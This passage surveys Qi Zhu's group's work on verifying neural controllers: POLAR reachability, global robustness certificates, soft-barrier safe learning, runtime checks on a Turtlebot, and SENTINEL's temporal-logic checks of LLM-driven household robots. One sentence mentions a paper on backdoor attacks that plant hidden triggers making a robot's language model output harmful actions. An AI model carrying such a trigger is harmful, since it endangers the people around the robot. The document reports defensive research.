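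The 2019 paper had argued against using Taylor models for the network because a Taylor expansion needs slopes, which ReLU lacks at its corner, and because the models came with no theoretical bound on the error. POLAR avoids the first problem because a Taylor model can contain any polynomial, including a Bernstein one, and it obtains an error bound by sampling each activation function. Where the function is smooth, POLAR also tries a Taylor expansion and keeps whichever approximation gives the smaller error after the next calculation. The approximation that is better for a single neuron can be worse after that step, and in one example from the POLAR paper, the one with the narrower error interval ended up with an interval almost twice as wide as the other's.

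POLAR also delays turning errors into boxes. An upright box drawn around a square rotated by 45 degrees is 1.41 times as wide as the square. Rotating and boxing the result eight times produces a box 16 times as wide as the original square, although eight rotations alone would return the square to its starting position. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Multiplying layers of weights can inflate errors in the same way, so POLAR stores the multiplications, combines them and draws the box once at the end. The extra bookkeeping grows quadratically with the number of layers, but the tighter sets also reduce the computation needed in later steps.

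The hardest test was a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables. POLAR computed 50 control steps in 1,271 seconds, while the competing tool Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to compute three. With the largest set of starting states the team tried, POLAR completed all 50 steps only when it used both the Bernstein polynomials and the delayed boxes.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues added a tighter error bound for ReLU. A Bernstein polynomial of ReLU never lies below it, and the gap is largest at the corner, x = 0, so evaluating the polynomial there gives the exact maximum error without sampling. For example, between −1 and 1 the degree-2 polynomial is ((x + 1)/2)², which is 0.25 at the corner, so the error interval is 0.25 wide. POLAR's general rule with ten samples would make it about 0.8 wide. On a ReLU controller for benchmark 5, the new version took 1.8 seconds and POLAR took 7.1.

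POLAR-Express also divides the work on each layer among processor threads. Using 12 threads cut the quadrotor from about 1,007 seconds to 529, but slowed down some small problems. For benchmark 1, the four papers together give these times in seconds:

| Controller | ReachNN | ReachNN* | POLAR | POLAR-Express, one thread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 3,184 | 29 | 13 | 0.17 |
| Sigmoid | 779 | 73 | 23 | 1.1 |
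| Tanh | undecided | undecided | 25 | 2.7 |
| ReLU and tanh | 589 | 72 | 13 | 0.17 |

Better algorithms explain only part of this progress. The 2019 runs used a different computer, and ReachNN* had a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues state that for networks without ReLU, the one-thread version of POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR, yet the sigmoid time fell from 23 seconds to 1.1. They tuned each tool's settings for each benchmark, which probably explains much of the difference. The fourfold gain on benchmark 5 is a better measure of the new ReLU method because both versions ran with the same settings.

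Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on 30 problems, and it was the only one that settled them all. CORA, one of the other tools, was faster at verifying a controller that turns a rigid body, taking 1.9 seconds against 8.6 for POLAR-Express with 12 threads. But on the quadrotor problem, the sets CORA computed did not contain the simulated paths, so they could not support a proof.

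### Reachability tools in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 running times are out of date, but tools still follow the same basic procedure. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, shows how to compute a box certain to contain every next state and then repeat the calculation from that box. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that a substantial share of recent work on verifying learned controllers uses reachability, because it scales better than checking every possible behaviour.

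Later work also supports keeping state and control together. In the 2023 comparison, a combination of Flow* and α,β-CROWN, a fast program for bounding network outputs, passed ranges from one program to the other and settled only 2 of the 30 problems. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also alternates between CROWN bounds for the controller and Taylor models for the plant, but it describes the controller's output as a linear function of the state plus an error. The calculation runs in parallel and is differentiable, so a training program can calculate how a small change to the controller would change the reachable set.

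Wide sets of states remain a weakness. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that nearly all current tools rely on Taylor expansions, which are accurate near one point but can fail across a whole set. For example, the function 1/(1 + 25x²) expands to 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ and so on. At x = 1 the function is about 0.04, but the expansion up to degree 10 gives about −9.4 million. Adding more terms increases the error, because the series converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2.

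Sigmoid functions have the same kind of limit, which gets stricter as the curve gets steeper. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which they fit to the whole interval. For the function above, the Taylor version gave a range 30 million times too wide, while the Chebyshev version of the same degree gave one 1.3 times too wide. Switching to Chebyshev polynomials let them prove some requirements that a Taylor version of their program had left undecided. The switch makes no difference when the system's equations are already polynomials. POLAR can avoid Taylor expansions inside the network, but it still uses them for the plant.

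Large systems and long time spans also remain difficult. Wang and colleagues concluded that the number of state variables, the length of each control step and the number of steps mattered most. Their successful quadrotor proof covers only 50 steps of a 12-variable model with a network of three 64-neuron layers. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) still treats exact reachable sets as infeasible to compute for nonlinear systems with neural controllers. Analysing many steps as a single calculation can limit the error added at every step, but the program then has to bound a much more complicated function.

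The benchmarks in Zhu's papers also let the network read the state directly, whereas a real vehicle must estimate it from cameras and other sensors. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) study an aircraft that taxis along a centreline using images from a wing-mounted camera. They argue that the usual set-based tools can be too cautious to certify such systems. They instead solve an equation for how close the aircraft would come to danger if every error were as harmful as possible.

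This method can find the exact boundary between safe and unsafe starting states when the controller is simple enough. For a neural controller, it generally has to use bounds on the network's output, which can again make it too cautious. It also assumes a limit on how far the estimated position can be from the true one. If an unfamiliar image causes a larger error, the proof no longer applies.

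## Safer learning, the present group and public statements, 2020 to 2026

A safety proof for a car that judges distance with a camera needs a limit on the error in the distance estimates. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022), Zhilu Wang, Huang and Zhu calculated how much error a small change to the image can cause, whether from random noise or an attacker. Zhilu Wang was then a PhD student in Zhu's group.

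Most earlier work dealt with local robustness, which is how much a network's output can change when one particular input changes slightly. A car could not do this calculation for images it has yet to see, and repeating it for every image as it arrives takes too long. Global robustness covers all inputs at once. A network is (δ, ε)-globally robust if any two inputs that differ by at most δ in every coordinate (for an image, every pixel) give outputs that differ by at most ε. The task is to find the smallest ε for a given δ.

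The direct method encodes two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input, and uses an optimiser to find the largest gap between their outputs. Each ReLU neuron adds a yes-or-no choice to each copy, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Dividing the network into small pieces is faster, but bounding each copy separately discards information about how close the two copies are. Zhilu Wang and his co-authors therefore added a variable at every neuron for the difference between the copies.

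They illustrate the effect with a network of three neurons. Its inputs a and b lie between −1 and 1, and each can change by 0.1:

- p = ReLU(a + 0.5b)
- q = ReLU(b − 0.5a)
- output = ReLU(p − q)

Both p and q lie between 0 and 1.5, and so does the output. A program that uses only these ranges has to allow for a gap of 1.5 between the copies. If it tracks differences, it can bound the change in each of the sums inside p and q by 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the output can move by at most 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2, which occurs when p and q are both positive and p − q equals 1.5a − 0.5b.

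The full method also replaces most ReLUs with straight-line bounds and treats exactly only those neurons where the bounds could be furthest off. On small networks that predict fuel consumption, it gave these results:

| Hidden neurons | Time, faster of two exact methods | Time, new method | True ε | Computed ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 16 | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
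| 32 | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |

The bound was 13% to 40% too large wherever the true value was available. The largest network, which classifies handwritten digits, had 5,824 hidden neurons and took 3.5 hours to analyze. For one of its outputs, the computed bound ε was 1.521, while a search for harmful changes had found a shift of 0.519. The true value lies between the two, so the bound may be almost three times the true value.

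A looser bound can still be good enough for a safety proof. In a simulated cruise-control system, a network estimated the distance to the car ahead from a camera image, and the system was provably safe if the estimate was off by no more than 0.14. The network's largest measured error on the unaltered images in the data set was 0.0730, though this was not a proven limit. A proof showed that changing every pixel by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels could add at most 0.0568, for a total of 0.1298.

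More than 1,000 minutes of simulation with deliberately altered images produced no error above 0.14. With changes of up to 5 levels, the error sometimes exceeded the limit, but the car stayed safe. With changes of 10 levels, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

The paper won a best paper award in the embedded systems track of the 2022 Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference (DATE). The conference had more than 735 submissions, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Zhilu Wang and Qi Zhu Win Best Paper Award*. According to IDEAS Lab's *News*, in December 2023 the AAAI conference accepted another paper that Zhu co-wrote, on repairing networks so that they provably meet a global robustness requirement.

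### Training a controller to avoid danger

Engineers usually try to verify a controller after training it, and retrain it if the proof fails. Yixuan Wang, Simon Sinong Zhan, Zhu and four others point out that many rounds of this may still produce no proof. In their 2023 paper, whose abstract appears in the NU IDEAS Lab publication list, they train the controller and search for its safety proof together. That approach needs a model of the system. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022), by Yixuan Wang, Zhan and colleagues, with Zhu as last author, addresses the harder case in which the controller has to learn in an unknown environment with random disturbances.

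The usual method of safe reinforcement learning assigns a cost to dangerous behaviour and limits the average total cost of a run, so safe steps can offset a dangerous one. Suppose each step at a safe distance has a cost of −1, each step inside the forbidden region has a cost of 5, and the total may not exceed 0. A run with nine safe steps and one step inside the region has a total of −4 and meets the limit.

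Yixuan Wang and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of ever entering the forbidden region. They used a barrier function B, which gives every state a number and has to meet four conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most η in every starting state.
- From any state, B does not increase on average at the next step.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most η. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with 5 cents, cannot borrow and plays only fair or losing games. The gambler's chance of ever reaching a dollar is at most 5%, because if it were higher, a gambler who stopped at a dollar would finish with more than 5 cents on average.

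Checking the last condition means averaging over many possible next steps from the same state. A real machine cannot return to the middle of a run and try again, so the program learns a simulator, which predicts the next state and how much it varies at random. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the controller in the real environment and fit the simulator to the results.
2. Train a second neural network to act as the barrier function on simulated runs.
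3. Adjust the controller to increase its reward and to bring the barrier closer to meeting its conditions.

The program can calculate how a small change to the controller would affect the simulated runs, so it can improve reward and safety together. The barrier is "soft" because the program checks the barrier's conditions only on samples from a learned simulator.

The team compared the method with PPO-L and FOCOPS, two methods that limit cost, and set a strict cost limit for FOCOPS to make it safer. They trained each controller five times and ran 500 simulations from random starting states for each example. The average share of runs that entered the forbidden region was:

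| Test | State variables | Soft barrier | PPO-L | FOCOPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple system with random noise | 2 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 0% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| Landing a rocket | 13 | 0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Steering a drone past an obstacle | 13 | 0% | 0% | 9% |

The safety sometimes came with lower reward. FOCOPS earned more on the pole and the drone, and PPO-L earned slightly more on the simplest system. An observed failure rate of 0% also leaves some doubt, since a controller with a true failure rate of 0.6% would still pass all 500 runs about one time in twenty. The method's own estimate was much more conservative, with a safety probability of at least 86.6% for the pole.

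Even that estimate is not a proof, because the theoretical result for the real environment requires unlimited training runs and a barrier that meets its conditions everywhere. In the experiments, B sometimes rose during a run. The bound also applies only to the finished controller, which may have been unsafe while it was learning. The method assumes smooth motion, so it cannot handle a robot's foot hitting the ground.

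Zhu also co-wrote papers on reinforcement learning with delayed feedback, where the controller learns the effect of an action only some time later. The IDEAS Lab lists two from 2024 and one from 2025, written with Huang's group at Southampton and others.

### Checking while the robot drives

A controller trained in an empty room may later meet obstacles, and a proof completed before the robot set out is then of little use. In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ran POLAR-Express on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, while it was moving. Huang and Zhu were among the five authors.

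The robot's neural network had learned to make a left turn by imitating 100 demonstrations without obstacles. The team then put obstacles of random size in its path. Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express computed the set of positions the robot could reach over the next ten steps under the network's control. If that set touched an obstacle, a simple backup controller took over and steered around it at a fixed distance. POLAR-Express kept checking the network, which regained control once its reachable set no longer touched an obstacle.

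This calculation is easier than a proof made at design time because it starts from the robot's current state and covers a short period. The robot got past both single and multiple obstacles. Looking 30 steps ahead rather than ten made it react earlier, but the backup controller was in charge for 32% of the journey instead of 27%, and the journey took about 89 seconds instead of 78. The calculation also took longer, and its overapproximation could grow over more steps.

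Yang and colleagues accepted a setting if its average calculation time was under 0.2 seconds. Zhu's scheduling work for cars had used worst-case times, because a single late result can cause an accident. In 0.2 seconds, the Turtlebot moves at most 4.4 centimetres, while a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 6 metres. The team suggested adding real-time scheduling methods as a next step.

Yang and colleagues also assumed, without proving it, that the backup controller was safe. They acknowledge that this controller could move the robot into a position from which the neural network cannot recover.

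### Household robots run by language models

From 2024, the group also published papers on language models that control machines. The IDEAS Lab's news lists a workshop paper on language models in self-driving cars and a 2025 conference paper on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger that makes a robot's language model output harmful actions.

A household robot needs safety rules about much more than position and speed. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, with Zhu as last author, wrote such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually". Two of their rules for an oven are:

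- G(OvenOn → not Nearby(Oven, KitchenPaper)): whenever the oven is on, there is no kitchen paper near it.
- G(OvenOn → F OvenOff): whenever the oven is on, someone or something eventually turns it off.

Suppose a robot turns on the oven, moves the paper away, cooks the food and turns the oven off. The kitchen is safe at the end, but the robot has broken the first rule. A program can detect this by checking the steps in order, without asking a person or another language model.

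SENTINEL applies the rules at three levels. It first gives the language model a rule in English and tests whether the model's translation is logically equivalent to the correct formula. It then checks the model's plan, a list of intermediate goals, before the robot acts. Finally, it runs the model's actions several times in a simulator and merges the runs into a tree that branches wherever they diverge. A second temporal logic can express requirements about every branch of the tree. Merging avoids rechecking the runs' shared beginnings and cut the time for 100 runs from 18 seconds to 0.8.

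The paper first appeared in October 2025, and a revised version includes newer models. The five strongest text-based models scored as follows:

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that were safe and reached the goal | Simulated runs that were safe and reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
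| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |

Zhan and colleagues found that models that translated the rules better also tended to make safer plans. This advantage did not hold in the simulated runs, where DeepSeek-V3.1, the best translator, did much worse than GPT-5.5. The drop in performance from planning to the runs is hard to interpret because the translation and planning tests used 91 tasks in one simulator, while the runs used 211 scenes in another.

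Some failures come from details that a plan leaves out. In 20 tasks that involved carrying a lit candle, none of GPT-5's 100 runs was both safe and successful. In one case, the software that moved the robot took the candle past a towel. The team added a rule that put out the candle whenever the robot detected something flammable nearby, but the rule failed in most of the tasks, partly because the danger was often out of view.

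A safety score can also be misleading by itself. On long tasks, the image-based model Gemma-3-27B stayed safe in 87.6% of runs but reached the goal in only 4.8%.

SENTINEL can also return the exact steps that broke a rule so the model can revise its plan. With up to three revisions, the share of Claude Opus 4.7's runs that were both safe and successful rose by 14.6 percentage points. When a second copy of the model judged the runs instead, the share rose by 8.5 points. That judge missed or misidentified the danger in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. The comparison somewhat favours SENTINEL because its rules both produced the feedback and defined what counted as safe.

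The team also tried one task on a real robot arm, which had to heat food in a microwave that contained an aluminium can. They tested a safe plan that removed the can first and an unsafe plan that did not. SENTINEL's assessment of each plan in simulation matched the result on the real arm.

SENTINEL provides weaker assurance than Zhu's work on reachable sets because it checks only sampled runs. Zhan and colleagues state that it can miss violations and gives no formal guarantee. They explain that a household has too many possible states to check them all, and that nobody has a workable mathematical model of what a language model will output.

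### The IDEAS Lab

Zhu's group at Northwestern is the Design Automation of Intelligent Systems Laboratory, or IDEAS Lab. In May 2026 the NU IDEAS Lab listed four PhD students:

- Anthony Goeckner works on robotics and teams of robots. Two of his 2024 papers with Zhu are about robots that patrol an area and have to reorganise when some of them break down or lose contact.
- Payal Mohapatra works on machine learning for people, using data from wearable sensors and other sources. She has studied fatigue in factory workers and ways to turn muscle signals into text for people who cannot speak aloud.
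- Simon Sinong Zhan works on reinforcement learning, formal methods and embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a robot or a simulated body. He is a lead author of *SENTINEL*.
- Xiangyu Shi works on embodied systems that use large language models.

According to IDEAS Lab's *Group Members*, Shuyue Lan (PhD 2021), whom Zhu had recruited at Riverside, is a software engineer at NVIDIA; Shichao Xu (PhD 2022) is a software engineer at Google; and Lixu Wang (PhD 2024) is a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Other PhD graduates went to Amazon, Meta and Aurora.

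Northwestern Engineering's faculty page lists Zhu as Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering and, by courtesy, of Computer Science. IEEE CEDA's biography still lists his earlier rank, associate professor. He represented young professionals on CEDA's executive committee from 2020 to 2023, was vice president for initiatives in 2024 and 2025, and became vice president for publicity in 2026.

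### What Zhu has said about AI safety

Zhu's public remarks on safety are mostly about engineering. When he won the DATE award in 2022, he told Northwestern Engineering that the group's goal was the "safe, robust, and secure application of machine learning techniques in practical intelligent systems".

He makes similar arguments with his co-authors. In the soft-barrier paper, Yixuan Wang and colleagues write that makers of self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems still hesitate to use reinforcement learning because of safety concerns. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Zhu and their co-authors argue that greater ability makes household robots more dangerous as well as more useful. Their examples are everyday accidents, such as a robot mixing incompatible cleaning chemicals or putting aluminium foil in a microwave.

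Zhu and Jingtong Hu of the University of Pittsburgh won a $600,000 grant from the National Science Foundation for FLEX, a project to make devices with learned components last longer. In Northwestern Engineering's 2023 article *Flexing the Lifespan of AI-Enabled Electronic Devices*, Zhu said that throwing away phones and computers that still work was no longer sustainable, economically or environmentally. He proposed algorithms that let a device keep learning after it is sold, so that it can adapt without new hardware.

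Such a device would be harder to verify, because a proof about its original network does not cover the network after more training. Checks during operation, like those on the Turtlebot, can use whichever network is in control at the time. The FLEX grant helped pay for that study.

Zhu does not appear to have spoken publicly about the risks of advanced AI or about AI regulation.
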